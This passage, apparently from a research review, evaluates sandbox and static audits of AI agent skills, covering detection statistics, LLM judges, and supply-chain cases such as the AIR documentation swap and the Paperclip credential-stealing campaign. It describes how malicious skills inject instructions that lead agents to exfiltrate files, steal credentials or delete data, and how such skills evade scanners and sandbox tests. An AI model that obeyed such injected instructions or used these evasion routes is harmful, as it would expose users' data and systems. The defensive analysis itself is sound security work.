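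Li and colleagues classed EmotionWise, the skill for scoring emotions in text, as malicious because it read local files and credentials and ran two shell commands, in addition to sending the text to its own service. None of this happened in the control. But a skill that calls an online service may well need a credential for it, and the published case doesn't specify which credentials EmotionWise read. If it read only the key for its own service, that access would be within the contract.

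### Completed effects and legitimate uses

SkillSentry accepts a violation only if a tool's result or a change on the machine confirms that the effect was completed. A failed command doesn't count, and neither does the agent's report that it has sent a file. The skill package must also contain something that explains the effect.

Truong-Le and colleagues grade the evidence instead of requiring completion. Each suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points for severity, and the system adjusts this according to whether the agent carried out the action, the package asked for it, or the agent merely talked about it. The total is

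S = min(100, highest score + 0.1 × sum of the other scores + B)

where B is a bonus of up to 15 points for independent evidence. A pattern worth 70 points, two worth 40 and a bonus of 5 would give 70 + 8 + 5 = 83. The small weight on the other scores prevents a pile of weak signs from counting as much as one serious action. Truong-Le and colleagues caution that the score is not a probability, and they haven't tested how much the results depend on these weights.

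Auditors also distinguish a statement in the agent's log from what prompted it. If the agent writes that it refused to send credentials, the log contains alarming words but no evidence that anything was sent. The auditor has to find the instruction in the skill before treating the refusal as a sign of the skill's bad intent, since a cautious agent might have misread a harmless file.

SkillSentry then reviews some findings for legitimate use. A language model checks whether the effect was necessary for the task and suitably limited, as when a client for an online service reads its own access token. The review can downgrade a finding but can't create one, and it doesn't change findings about completed effects outside the contract.

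*From Instructions to Exploits* describes a presentation skill whose instructions tell the agent always to run a "backup" script after editing a presentation. The script sends the finished file to a fixed outside server. That upload would be the advertised function of a backup service, but this skill offers to create, edit and analyse presentations, none of which requires storing a copy on an outside server.

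SkillSentry reports a skill as "unsafe" if at least one effect passes all these checks. If none does, but a required test never reached the suspected behaviour, it reports the skill as "unresolved". An installer that treats "unresolved" as a pass loses the benefit of the separate verdict, because a missing library or an agent's refusal would then count in the skill's favour.

### What each check contributes

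Li and colleagues removed the checks one at a time and measured the false-positive rate on the two collections that include benign skills.

| Version | SkillTrustBench | MalSkillBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks | 4.15% | 2.33% | 3.24% |
| Without the control comparison | 8.00% | 12.00% | 10.00% |
| Without verifying completed effects | 18.18% | 50.00% | 34.09% |
| Without the review of legitimate uses | 8.00% | 12.00% | 10.00% |

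The direction of the effects makes sense because each check exists to discard weak findings, but their sizes are much less certain. As with the other reduced versions of SkillSentry, the sample appears to be small. Rates of 8% and 12% would match two and three false alarms, each out of 25 benign skills.

The 34.09% figure, which is the average of 18.18% and 50%, looks even weaker. Given the published precision and recall, 18.18% is consistent with 2 false alarms among 11 benign skills, and 50% with 1 among 2. The most striking number in the comparison may therefore rest on three wrongly flagged skills. The totals may be smaller because skills without a definite verdict were left out of the count.

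Comparing any of these rows to the full system is also problematic, because removing a check that only discards findings should never make SkillSentry miss more harmful skills. But recall on SkillTrustBench fell from 96.12% to 76.00% when Li and colleagues removed the control comparison, and by the same amount when they removed the review of legitimate uses. Different test samples could explain this drop and part of the rise in false alarms. The experiment supports keeping the checks but doesn't establish which one matters most.

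### How far to trust the judge

In most of these systems, a language model interprets the traces. Li and colleagues tested the effect of using different models to design the tests and judge the results. Scores averaged 93.57% when the same model did both and 73.89% when two different models were used. These scores are F1 on the two collections with benign skills and recall on HarmfulSkillBench. Using the same model for both tasks gave the best result in 10 of 12 comparisons.

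Li and colleagues explain that the two stages need a consistent reading of the contract. The scores measure agreement with the benchmarks' labels, so the matched pairs got more verdicts right, rather than just agreeing with each other more often. Still, a 20-point gap is a concern for a method whose verdicts are supposed to rest on observed effects, because it suggests that much of the verdict depends on how the judge interprets the test's purpose.

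Language models are more reliable judges when the question is narrow. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled 200 samples of coding agents' behaviour, and language models agreed well with them on whether an agent had read certain files or damaged its environment. The models did worse on whether the agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking a long log from start to finish. Deciding whether a skill stayed within its contract is closer to judging whether an agent followed its instructions.

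A judge given detailed criteria can agree closely with a human. The judge in *SkillForgeBench* (2026) agreed with a human on about 96% of 941 decisions. Two runs of the same judge disagreed on 3.29%, nearly as often as either disagreed with the human, so part of the remaining error is chance. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) first applies fixed checks to the final state of a simulated phone and uses a language model only for the ambiguous runs. A human expert agreed with the model on 70 of 76 such runs. Most disagreements were about whether the agent had taken in the malicious content before it stopped, not whether it had begun a risky action.

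A judge's high overall agreement with a human can hide frequent false positives in its causal verdicts. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared an agent's answers with and without stored memories, which is the same design as running a task with and without a skill. The judge had to identify unsafe behaviour caused by the memories. It agreed with a human on 90.6% of 855 pairs and flagged all 81 in which the human found such behaviour, but it also flagged 80 in which the human didn't. About half of the pairs it flagged were therefore false positives. A causal verdict depends on judging both runs correctly, and an error in either can create a false difference.

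Asking several models to vote helps only if they make different mistakes. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used four main judges to identify the step at which an agent's run went wrong. Two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than with the older judges, and the study concludes that the four judges effectively provided only two sets of opinions. An auditor can avoid some of this uncertainty by using ordinary software to check simple facts. For example, it can compare lists of files from before and after a run without interpreting anything.

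### Deleted files in the Oura case

Oura-briefing deleted files without the confirmation its description promised. In the run with the skill, its helper script accessed two of the decoys and deleted files in the cleanup folder. Those files stayed in place in the run without the skill. SkillSentry repeated the deletion test and got the same result.

This answers most of an auditor's questions. The package contains the deletion command, the command ran, and the files disappeared. The control run adds little because the script that deleted the files belongs to the skill. The skill broke the rule against deleting files before confirmation. That rule is a trace property, so one run was enough to show the violation.

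A careful reader of the script could have reached the same verdict, because the evidence was already in the package. Skill Vetter misread it and rated the skill normal with a confidence of 0.95, and the run corrected that mistake.

It's less clear that the skill deserves the label "malicious", which SkillSentry gave it with the same confidence of 0.95. The script deletes files from a temporary folder and a cache, and many legitimate programs do that without asking. The deletion exceeds the contract only because the description promised a confirmation. The run can't show whether the author intended harm or forgot to write the confirmation step.

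### A payload that the agent refused to run

Lan and Xiao's Runtime Skill Audit (RSA) labels a skill unsafe if the trace shows a malicious branch, even if the agent blocks it. RSA has four possible verdicts, which are "benign executed", "harmful executed", "harmful blocked" and "uncertain". "Benign executed" means that the agent completed the task without harmful side effects, and "harmful executed" means that harmful actions took place. "Harmful blocked" means that the agent recognised harmful behaviour and refused to carry it out.

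The skill report-brief-sync received the verdict "harmful blocked" because the agent refused to run its upload script. SkillSentry's rules would give a different result because nothing was completed. If the planned test was to trigger the upload, the refusal would leave the test "unresolved". Oura-briefing would count as harmful under either definition if the judge accepted the missing confirmation as a security problem.

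If a verdict requires a completed effect, it depends on the agent used in the test. A cautious model would leave report-brief-sync unresolved, while a more compliant one might send the false login file and cause the skill to be judged unsafe, even though the package and its author's intention are the same in both cases. Counting the refusal in the skill's favour would mislead a user whose own agent is less cautious than the auditor's.

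RSA's definition avoids this but loses some of the certainty that a run is supposed to provide. Lan and Xiao describe the malicious branch as reachable, although the agent never ran the script. They base this on the code the agent read, so the judgment can be wrong in the same ways as any other reading. A legitimate security tool might include sample attack code for its own tests. If an agent refused to run that sample, the tool could receive a "harmful blocked" verdict. Truong-Le and colleagues try to prevent this by not treating attack terms in test files or defensive documentation as direct evidence of malice.

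An auditor could settle part of the question by running the refused script directly in the sandbox, with fake versions of the login file and the outside server. SkillSentry tested Mission Control's setup script this way. A completed upload would show that the agent was right about the script, but not how often an agent would run it for a real user.

Until someone does that, an installer who sees "harmful blocked" learns that the skill contains a theft routine and that no data left the machine. An installer who sees only "unresolved" gets no such warning and can't distinguish report-brief-sync from a harmless formatter whose test stopped because a library was missing.

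## How reading and running compare on the same skills

Three research groups have compared sandbox systems, which run skills, with tools that only read them, using skills already labelled malicious or benign. Their results favour running mainly because it raises fewer false alarms. In all three studies, at least one reading tool caught a larger share of the malicious skills than the sandbox system did in at least one collection, though a few of these tools did so by also flagging a large share of the benign skills.

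### Fewer false alarms

Lan and Xiao tested Runtime Skill Audit (RSA) on 50 malicious and 50 benign skills for OpenClaw. The malicious skills follow attacks from two published collections, including credential theft, misuse of payment accounts and poisoned installers. The benign ones come from OpenClaw's public skills, and their labels are based on an earlier study and a manual check. Six configurations of existing scanners examined the same 100 skills. Accuracy in the table is the share of the 100 skills that an audit classified correctly.

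| Audit | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 88% | 8% | 90% |
| SkillScanner, default | 70% | 12% | 79% |
| Aguara | 64% | 14% | 75% |
| Semgrep, custom rules | 34% | 0% | 67% |
| SkillScanner with a language model | 98% | 90% | 54% |
| Semgrep, generic rules | 0% | 2% | 49% |
| ClawScan | 2% | 6% | 48% |

SkillScanner is a community tool for OpenClaw, not Cisco's Skill Scanner. The paper lists the default SkillScanner's accuracy as 77%, but the tool caught 35 of 50 malicious skills and cleared 44 of 50 benign ones, which is 79%. RSA's lead is therefore 11 percentage points, not the published 13.

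With only 50 skills of each kind, these rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fits the result, is about 76% to 94% for RSA's recall and 3% to 19% for its false-positive rate. RSA wrongly flagged four benign skills and the default SkillScanner flagged six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. RSA's advantage over that scanner is in recall. The SkillScanner version that uses a language model caught 49 of the 50 malicious skills, more than RSA, but it also flagged 45 of the 50 benign ones, so its warnings barely help to tell the two kinds apart.

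Some of RSA's catches may also owe more to reading than to running, because the 88% includes any skills with the verdict "harmful blocked".

Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry with seven configurations of three reading tools: NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Cisco's scanner, and Skill Vetter, a language-model reviewer they ran in two harnesses. These results are for the two collections that include benign skills.

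| Audit | SkillTrustBench: recall | False positives | MalSkillBench: recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector, static | 82.13% | 28.36% | 47.21% | 20.70% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 91.15% | 45.22% | 53.25% | 20.88% |
| Cisco, default | 79.13% | 30.49% | 44.68% | 13.08% |
| Cisco, data flow | 81.15% | 37.13% | 51.75% | 18.20% |
| Cisco with a language model | 97.03% | 53.68% | 96.15% | 38.78% |
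| Skill Vetter in Hermes | 96.96% | 42.85% | 97.62% | 9.15% |
| Skill Vetter in OpenClaw | 97.52% | 49.48% | 98.73% | 3.88% |
| SkillSentry | 96.12% | 4.15% | 94.74% | 2.33% |

On SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry caught almost the same share of malicious skills as Cisco's scanner with a language model, but Cisco's scanner also flagged more than half of the benign ones. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to SkillSentry's control runs and its check against the advertised task.

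Truong-Le and colleagues found a similar gap. Their complete system, which combines static findings with evidence from a run, caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 60 benign ones. Cisco's scanner, using a language model, also caught 68 but wrongly flagged 40. However, they ran Cisco's scanner with an 8-billion-parameter model, while a 122-billion-parameter model made the final decisions in their own system, so some of the gap probably comes from the better model.

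### Where reading did as well or better

On MalSkillBench, Skill Vetter in OpenClaw scored an F1 of 97.44% without running any skills, compared with 96.43% for SkillSentry. Skill Vetter caught more of the malicious skills but raised slightly more false alarms.

A one-point difference means little because the two audits don't seem to have been scored on the same skills. Skill Vetter's figures fit the full collection of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. SkillSentry's do not, because no whole number of catches out of 3,944 gives its recall of 94.74%. Its figures do fit a sample of 100 skills, with 54 of 57 malicious skills caught and one false alarm among 43 benign ones, or a multiple of that sample. If the sample had 57 malicious skills, the 95% interval for recall would run from about 86% to 98%.

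The SkillTrustBench figures have a similar problem. An audit's precision, recall and false-positive rate together determine what share of its test set was malicious, and that share is 70% for the reading tools but about 51% for SkillSentry. This could be because Li and colleagues left out skills for which SkillSentry returned "unresolved". If so, its 96.12% recall would cover only the skills on which it reached a verdict, and a user would get no answer about the rest. The difference in false-positive rates is too large to be chance, but it could be smaller on the full collection.

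Li and colleagues also tested clean skills with a harmful function inserted. SkillSpector with a language model had the highest average F1, at 89.63% compared with 86.32% for SkillSentry, but it also had a higher false-positive rate, at 29.47% compared with 3.94%. The better choice depends on how much trouble false alarms cause.

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the third sandbox system, SkillDetonate. It runs a skill in a single agent session, replaces the contents of sensitive files with markers, and follows the markers through files, programs and the agent's own text. Fixed rules decide the verdict, so no language model has to judge the trace. SkillDetonate reports a skill if marked data goes to a server outside an approved list, if the skill writes outside permitted folders, or if it installs or runs a program from an untrusted source. When Ji and colleagues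 switched off the marker tracking, the share of benign skills wrongly flagged rose from 2% to 16%, while detection hardly changed.

The headline result is a 97% detection rate with a 2% false-positive rate on SkillJect, a collection of generated attacks. The detection rate is an average over the original skills and rewritten versions of them. The false-positive rate is based on only about 50 distinct benign skills, each in three versions.

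Ji and colleagues also tested SkillDetonate on real malicious skills from MalSkillBench. For comparison, they ran Cisco's scanner on the same skills and simply asked the agent and model that SkillDetonate uses whether each skill was malicious. The table gives detection rates for skills in their original form.

| Audit | Generated skills | Real skills |
|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate | 98.0% | 87.6% |
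| Cisco | 64.0% | 98.6% |
| Same agent, asked for a verdict | 55.3% | 84.1% |

On the generated skills, SkillDetonate's detection rate was 43 percentage points higher than that of the same agent asked for a verdict. On the real skills it was only 3.5 points higher, or about 22 of 622 skills, and Cisco's scanner beat both. Most of the real skills copy ClawHavoc's method and openly list malware as a prerequisite, so running them can reveal little that reading them does not.

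SkillDetonate missed real skills mostly because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't carry it out. Other skills needed a server that no longer existed, or an account or access key that the sandbox lacked. A few ran past the 15-minute limit.

The 87.6% also leaves out some difficult cases. Ji and colleagues started with 703 real skills and kept the 622 whose harmful effect they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. An auditor who received the other 81 would still have had to deal with them. Counting them all as misses lowers SkillDetonate's recall to about 78%.

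Ji and colleagues label Cisco's scanner "static" in this test, but it used about 5,600 tokens per skill. A scanner that only applies rules uses none, so it probably used a language model. The 98.6% is also close to the 98.2% that Guo and colleagues measured with a language model, and far above the scanner's result with rules alone. The result is best read as a success for semantic audits.

All three groups found that static detection falls sharply when someone rewrites malicious skills to look harmless, while runtime detection largely holds. But the rewriting in these tests was aimed at tools that read skills, so the results are weaker evidence about skills designed to behave well in a sandbox.

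### How the choice of test skills affects the scores

Each of the three groups tested a system it had built, chose the competing tools and their settings, and had an incentive to get the best results from its own system. The competitors' scores can be checked in one case. On MalSkillBench, Li and colleagues measured 96.15% recall and 38.78% false positives for Cisco's scanner with a language model, where Guo and colleagues had measured 92.7% and 36.6%. The scores of the three sandbox systems have no such independent check.

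The way MalSkillBench was built also favours sandbox tests. Guo and colleagues generated 3,757 candidate skills and kept the 3,214 whose expected behaviour their own sandbox could confirm. When a candidate failed, they gave the generator feedback on the failure and had it try again, up to three times. The collection therefore consists largely of attacks that appear within six minutes when the skill is given a request that matches its advertised purpose. A skill whose attack depends on a rare condition would probably have been excluded.

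If a sandbox audit caught 95% of the accepted skills but none of the 543 rejected candidates, its recall would fall from 95% to 81% when measured on all the candidates. This estimate is pessimistic because some rejected candidates were simply broken and would never have harmed anyone. A reader could still have found the harmful text in many of them.

For skills with harmful instructions, the filter is looser than SkillSentry's own standard. Guo and colleagues also accepted cases in which the agent recognised the attack and refused, whereas SkillSentry requires a completed effect. Some skills in the collection may therefore be hard for SkillSentry to catch when the agent running them is cautious.

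The benign half of MalSkillBench probably favours tools that read skills. These skills had passed ClawHub's screening, which includes a review by a language model, so skills that look suspicious to such a reviewer were less likely to be included. This may partly explain why Skill Vetter in OpenClaw wrongly flagged 3.88% of the benign skills in MalSkillBench but 49.48% of those in SkillTrustBench. The false-positive rate of Cisco's scanner with a language model varied about as much, from an average of 4.88% on the two collections of clean skills with inserted attacks to 53.68% on SkillTrustBench.

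A false-positive rate therefore depends on the tool, the benign skills it is tested on, and how much of each skill it is given. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), another test collection, warns against comparing its scores for static scanners with those from tests that use complete packages, language models or runtime behaviour. For instance, scoring 97% against RSA's 88% does not show that SkillDetonate is better, because the two systems were tested on different attacks.

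### Ten thousand skills

Suppose that a registry holds 10,000 skills and that 5% of them, or 500, are malicious. On the SkillTrustBench rates, Cisco's scanner with a language model would flag

0.9703 × 500 ≈ 485 malicious skills and 0.5368 × 9,500 ≈ 5,100 benign ones.

Cisco's scanner would flag 485 malicious skills and 5,100 benign ones, a precision of about 9%. SkillSentry would flag 481 malicious skills and 394 benign ones, a precision of 55%. Cisco's scanner would miss 15 malicious skills and SkillSentry would miss 19, so the two differ far more in how many benign skills they flag than in how many malicious ones they miss.

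The MalSkillBench rates lead to a different conclusion.

| Audit | Rates from | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco with a language model | SkillTrustBench | 485 | 5,100 | 9% |
| SkillSentry | SkillTrustBench | 481 | 394 | 55% |
| Skill Vetter in OpenClaw | MalSkillBench | 494 | 369 | 57% |
| SkillSentry | MalSkillBench | 474 | 221 | 68% |

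A good reader comes fairly close to the sandbox if the registry's honest skills resemble those in MalSkillBench, but if they are more like those in SkillTrustBench, a reader's correct warnings are hard to find among thousands of false ones. A registry could find out which applies by running a reader on a few hundred of its own skills and checking the warnings by hand.

The 5% is an assumption, though it is close to one recent estimate. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from SkillsMP and ClawHub and judged 338 (5.4%) to be malicious or suspicious. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published as tools for attacking computer systems, and whether those count as malicious depends on policy. Language models also made the judgments, and human review of the flagged skills was still under way.

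Other counts are much lower. Liu and colleagues confirmed only 0.16% of the skills in their collection as malicious, although many triggers stayed dormant. If 1% of the skills in the example were malicious, SkillSentry's precision would fall from 55% to 19% and that of Cisco's scanner from 9% to 2%. At 0.16%, only about one in 28 of SkillSentry's warnings would be correct. A registry could not then remove skills automatically based on a single sandbox verdict, and someone would have to look at the evidence first.

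### What a run costs

Li and colleagues timed all the audits on 200 skills from SkillTrustBench. SkillSentry took 119 seconds per skill, and the reading tools took between 2 and 51. The difference in tokens was much larger. SkillSentry's models read about 188,000 tokens per skill, while Cisco's scanner with a language model used about 9,000 and Skill Vetter about 3,000. Each SkillSentry test consists of four runs, and a model then reads the traces.

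The time and tokens needed vary with the skills. On 200 skills from MalSkillBench, SkillSentry needed 78 seconds and about 94,000 input tokens per skill. Other designs use fewer tokens. Ji and colleagues report that SkillDetonate took 153 seconds per skill but used only about 14,000 tokens, because it runs each skill once and uses fixed rules to judge the result.

For the 10,000 skills in the example, SkillSentry would need 1.9 billion input tokens and 332 hours of machine time, which a registry could spread over many computers. Cisco's scanner would need about 90 million tokens and 140 hours. Someone also has to examine the warnings. At ten minutes each, Cisco's 5,585 warnings would take 931 hours and SkillSentry's 875 would take 146. On these figures, running the skills is worth the money, because SkillSentry would save 785 hours of human work for about 1.8 billion additional tokens, which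 would cost $1,800 at an assumed price of one dollar per million.

The case for the sandbox is much weaker at the MalSkillBench rates. Skill Vetter would produce 863 warnings and SkillSentry 695, so the sandbox would save only 28 hours of human work, and it would miss 20 more malicious skills. The ten-minute assumption doesn't account for the record that a sandbox run leaves of what happened, which makes each warning easier to check and to defend to the skill's author.

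### When a cheap scan decides which skills get run

One way to save money is to scan every skill cheaply and investigate only those that look suspicious. *SkillsMetric* (2026), a study of static detection, proposes doing this in three stages. A static scan processes more than 100 skills a second, a language model reviews the roughly 2% that the scan can't confidently classify, and a sandbox provides the final check. The study estimates that this reduces the cost about fiftyfold.

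A skill that the first scan wrongly clears never reaches the later stages, so the recall of the whole process can't exceed that of the first scan. The table applies this to the 10,000 skills using the SkillTrustBench rates, with SkillSentry as the sandbox. It assumes that SkillSentry does equally well on the skills the first scan flags and the ones it clears, which may not be true.

| First scan | Skills run | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | Machine time |
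|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 481 | 394 | 332 hours |
| SkillSpector, static | 3,105 | 395 | 112 | 110 hours |
| Cisco with a language model | 5,585 | 466 | 212 | 326 hours |

Running only the skills that SkillSpector's static rules flag saves two-thirds of the time and avoids most of the false alarms, but it lets 105 malicious skills through instead of 19. At the rates reported in MalSkillBench, far more would get through, because the rules catch only 47% of the malicious skills and the rest would never be run. Scanning first with Cisco's scanner misses few malicious skills, but it saves almost no time because the scanner is slow and flags so many benign skills. It would still save about 40% of the input tokens.

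The number of skills that reach the sandbox depends heavily on which scanner screens them first. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared scanner results for 67,453 versions of ClawHub skills. VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of them and SkillSpector 48.71%, with little overlap. If only flagged versions went on to the sandbox, it would receive about 5,200 with VirusTotal as the first scanner and nearly 33,000 with SkillSpector.

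A first scan may also skip the files that matter most. *SkillsMetric* scanned a large collection of skills without examining the scripts that came with SKILL.md, and flagged 1.75% of the skills. It describes this share as a lower bound, because malicious code is usually in the scripts, and proposes scanning the scripts of the 2,414 flagged skills next. That would help confirm or dismiss those warnings, but it would miss any skill with an innocent SKILL.md and a harmful script, because the first scan would already have cleared it.

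Measuring what a static analysis filter misses requires running the skills it would have rejected. Pandey and colleagues ran all but three of their 6,309 skills, whatever static analysis had found. Static analysis alone flagged 292 skills as threats, runs alone flagged 33, and both methods flagged 11. If static analysis had decided which skills to run, the 33, about 10% of all flagged skills, would have gone unnoticed.

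Nobody has confirmed how many of the 33 are malicious. Most skills ran only once and without a control run, so the agent itself may have caused some of the suspicious actions. The runs also exercised only a small part of what the skills could do. Half of the skills appeared able to run shell commands, but only about one in twelve was observed doing so. More targeted tests might have found more threats among the skills that static analysis had cleared.

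Static findings can be useful for more than choosing which skills to run. Truong-Le and colleagues also gave their judging models static findings about the same 140 skills, both with and without evidence from a run.

| Evidence | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's text only | 54 | 21 |
| Text and static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Text and a run | 63 | 5 |
| Text, static findings and a run | 68 | 5 |

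Judges who saw static findings without a run of the skill became far too cautious, and their catches fell by almost half. When they also saw a run, the static findings led to five more catches and no additional false alarms. The test was small and the five extra catches could be due to chance, but it suggests that a registry should pass the results of its lightweight static scan to the judges as evidence and choose which skills to run partly on other grounds.

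A registry that can't run every skill can still examine a random sample of those its scan has cleared, to estimate how many malicious ones it misses. Pandey and colleagues read every file in 140 skills drawn at random from the 5,971 they had judged benign, and found no missed threats. With 95% confidence, this means that less than about 2.1% of the skills judged benign are malicious. As many as 125 malicious skills could therefore remain among the 5,971, compared with the 338 that the study had flagged.

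## What a clean sandbox run proves, and for how long

Pandey and colleagues found no threats in 140 skills they had judged benign, but they couldn't rule out that about 2% of such skills were malicious. Repeated runs of a single skill leave the same kind of doubt. If the document formatter runs 20 times in a sandbox without a violation, it may be harmless, but a skill that commits a violation in one run out of ten would also get through 20 runs cleanly about 12% of the time.

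### The limit after n clean runs

Let p be the probability that a run of the skill contains a violation. If n runs are independent, the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the auditor rejects every value of p that would produce n clean runs less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

so the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is

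p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for about 20 runs or more, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 52.7% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An auditor who always uses this formula will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular formatter's rate is below 13.9% also depends on how common harmful skills are, so it need not be 95%.

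A single clean run is weak evidence of how often a skill does harm. SkillDetonate runs each skill once, as do Truong-Le and colleagues. One run will usually catch a skill that does harm nearly every time, but it has a two-in-three chance of missing one that does harm in a third of runs.

In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan to use the same formula to test how reliably coding agents load a relevant skill. To show a rate above 95%, they need ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4 trials without a miss, so they require 60. They will then run 60 new trials, because a perfect record overstates the reliability of skills that were chosen for it. They will also report the trials from every attempt, including failed ones.

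Registries need a similar precaution if publishers can resubmit rejected skills. A skill with a 10% violation rate has a 12% chance of passing a test of 20 runs. If its publisher submits it ten times and the registry looks only at the latest test, the skill has a 73% chance of passing at least once.

Whether a limit of 1% is low enough depends on how many people use the skill. The security company Zenity (2026) reports that one malicious skill collected more than 250,000 installs before anyone detected it. If a skill that popular had a violation rate of 1% and ran once per install, it would cause 2,500 violations. An auditor who wanted to rule out more than one expected violation would need about 750,000 clean runs. Even 300 runs, at the 153 seconds SkillDetonate takes for each, would occupy a machine for nearly 13 hours per skill.

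A clean verdict is more reassuring when most skills are harmless. In the previous section's example of 10,000 skills, 5% of them malicious, SkillSentry would clear 9,125 at its SkillTrustBench rates, and only 19 of those, or 0.2%, would be malicious. This figure depends on real attacks being as easy to trigger in a sandbox as those in the test collection.

### When the trigger never occurs in a test

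The formula works only if the test runs are like a random sample of real use. Let q be the share of real tasks that meet a trigger, p₁ the violation rate when the trigger is present and p₀ the rate when it's absent. The overall rate is then

p = (1 − q) × p₀ + q × p₁

If no test contains the trigger, the runs measure only p₀. Suppose the formatter always uploads private files when a draft contains tracked changes, and 5% of real drafts contain them. After 300 clean runs on drafts without tracked changes, the auditor would calculate an upper limit of 1%, although the true rate is 5%. With 3,000 clean runs of the same tests, the limit would fall to 0.1%, even further from the true rate.

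Trying every combination of conditions isn't practical, because just twenty yes-or-no conditions have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing each one once at SkillDetonate's speed would take a single machine about five years, and one clean run would still leave a limit of 95% for that combination. Reading the skill to find likely triggers shortens the list, but only by the conditions the reader can rule out as irrelevant. Software and models can also act differently when someone is testing them.

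The auditor also has to leave out runs that never reached the behaviour in question. *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful skills on eight combinations of model and harness. It found that many attacks failed only because the agent never engaged with the file containing the harmful content, and that the attack success rate rose sharply when it did. If an auditor runs a skill 300 times but the agent opens the relevant file in only 60 of those runs, the upper limit on the rate of harm after the file is opened is 4.9%, not 1%.

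### What a result depends on

A clean result applies to the configuration that the auditor tested. That configuration includes:

- the version of the package and of anything it downloads
- the model and its settings
- the harness and its version
- the agent's permissions
- the other skills installed
- the services the agent can reach, and whether they are real or simulated
- the length of the session and anything left over from earlier ones

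The result of a sandbox run can depend heavily on which model runs the skill. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested four models in OpenClaw with harmful instructions in a skill's documentation. Claude Sonnet acted on them in 75.0% of cases, Gemini in 40.0%, GPT-5.4 in 35.0% and Claude Opus in 3.3%. If a particular skill had these rates, an auditor who ran it 20 times with Opus would have about an even chance of seeing no violation, while a user running it with Sonnet would probably have one on the first run.

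The models differed less when the harmful content was in a script. Sonnet and Opus ran the scripts every time, Gemini 98.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 77.1%. A test result for a script may therefore carry over to another model better than a result for written instructions. If a registry doesn't know which models its users run, it would do best to test with one that complies readily, as Sonnet did here, because a clean result is then stronger evidence.

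*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) kept the harness the same and changed the model. In Claude Code, 21 of 155 attacks succeeded with Claude Opus 4.6 and 50 with GLM-5.1. *HarnessSafe* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in two harnesses, and attacks succeeded 3.96% of the time in Codex and 5.20% in OpenClaw. That study ran each case once, so such a small difference may be due to chance.

*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) compared two complete agents on skills written by six different models. Gemini CLI executed the harmful command, or showed that it intended to, in 95.5% to 96.8% of attempts, depending on which model had written the skill. Qwen Code did so in 67.7% to 76.9%. The outcome depended more on which agent ran the skill than on which model wrote it.

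Session length matters because some skills do nothing harmful the first time they run. Ning and colleagues tested 192 attacks in which the first task appears to go normally but changes the skill's own files, and the harm follows when a later task uses the altered skill. These attacks succeeded up to 69.3% of the time. A sandbox that runs one task and then deletes everything would miss the harm. An auditor could still detect the preparation by comparing the skill's folder before and after the run, and could then run a second task with the altered copy.

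Lan and Xiao run each skill with no other skill enabled. This makes it easier to tell which skill caused an action, but it doesn't show what the skill does alongside others. Lee and colleagues plan trials that vary the number of other skills, up to 140, to find out how that number affects whether the agent loads the relevant one.

### The AIR demonstration

In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed that a skill can become harmful without any change to its package. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR published a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page using Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill told the agent to follow setup documentation on an outside site instead of including its own instructions. The site had Stitch in its name but belonged to AIR.

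At first, the link led to the real Stitch documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by skills.sh all marked the skill safe when AIR tested it. A skill collection with around 36,000 GitHub stars accepted the skill after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram.

After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script, which sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR claims the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, also attributes the number to the company. Nobody has confirmed it independently, and AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. The method would work just as well if the true number were much smaller.

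A sandbox run before the swap would probably have been clean too, because the agent would have followed genuine instructions and the trace would have shown an ordinary installation. Three hundred clean runs would have put an upper limit of 1% on the rate of a behaviour that AIR could introduce for every user the next day.

The address was in the package, and a reviewer who checked its owner would have found that it wasn't Google's. But the harmful instructions didn't exist yet, so neither reading the package nor running it in a sandbox could have revealed them.

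### The Paperclip skills

A criminal campaign in July changed the skills themselves. In *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the research group Zenity Labs traced the campaign to an account that copied the code and skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The account creates the imitation and its web address |
| 5 July | skills.sh records the first installs; the skill files are unchanged copies |
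| 6 July | Malicious code enters the surrounding code repository; the skills' setup documents are still clean |
| 11 July | The account adds a harmful setup document in seven places |
| 30 July | It adds another way of starting the malware |
| 2 August | Vercel, which owns skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, remove the skills |

The harmful document told the agent to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys. By 2 August, the counters for this family of skills showed more than 1.7 million installs. The number of victims is unknown because the counters don't count separate users, and the total adds up several skills that were often in the same repository.

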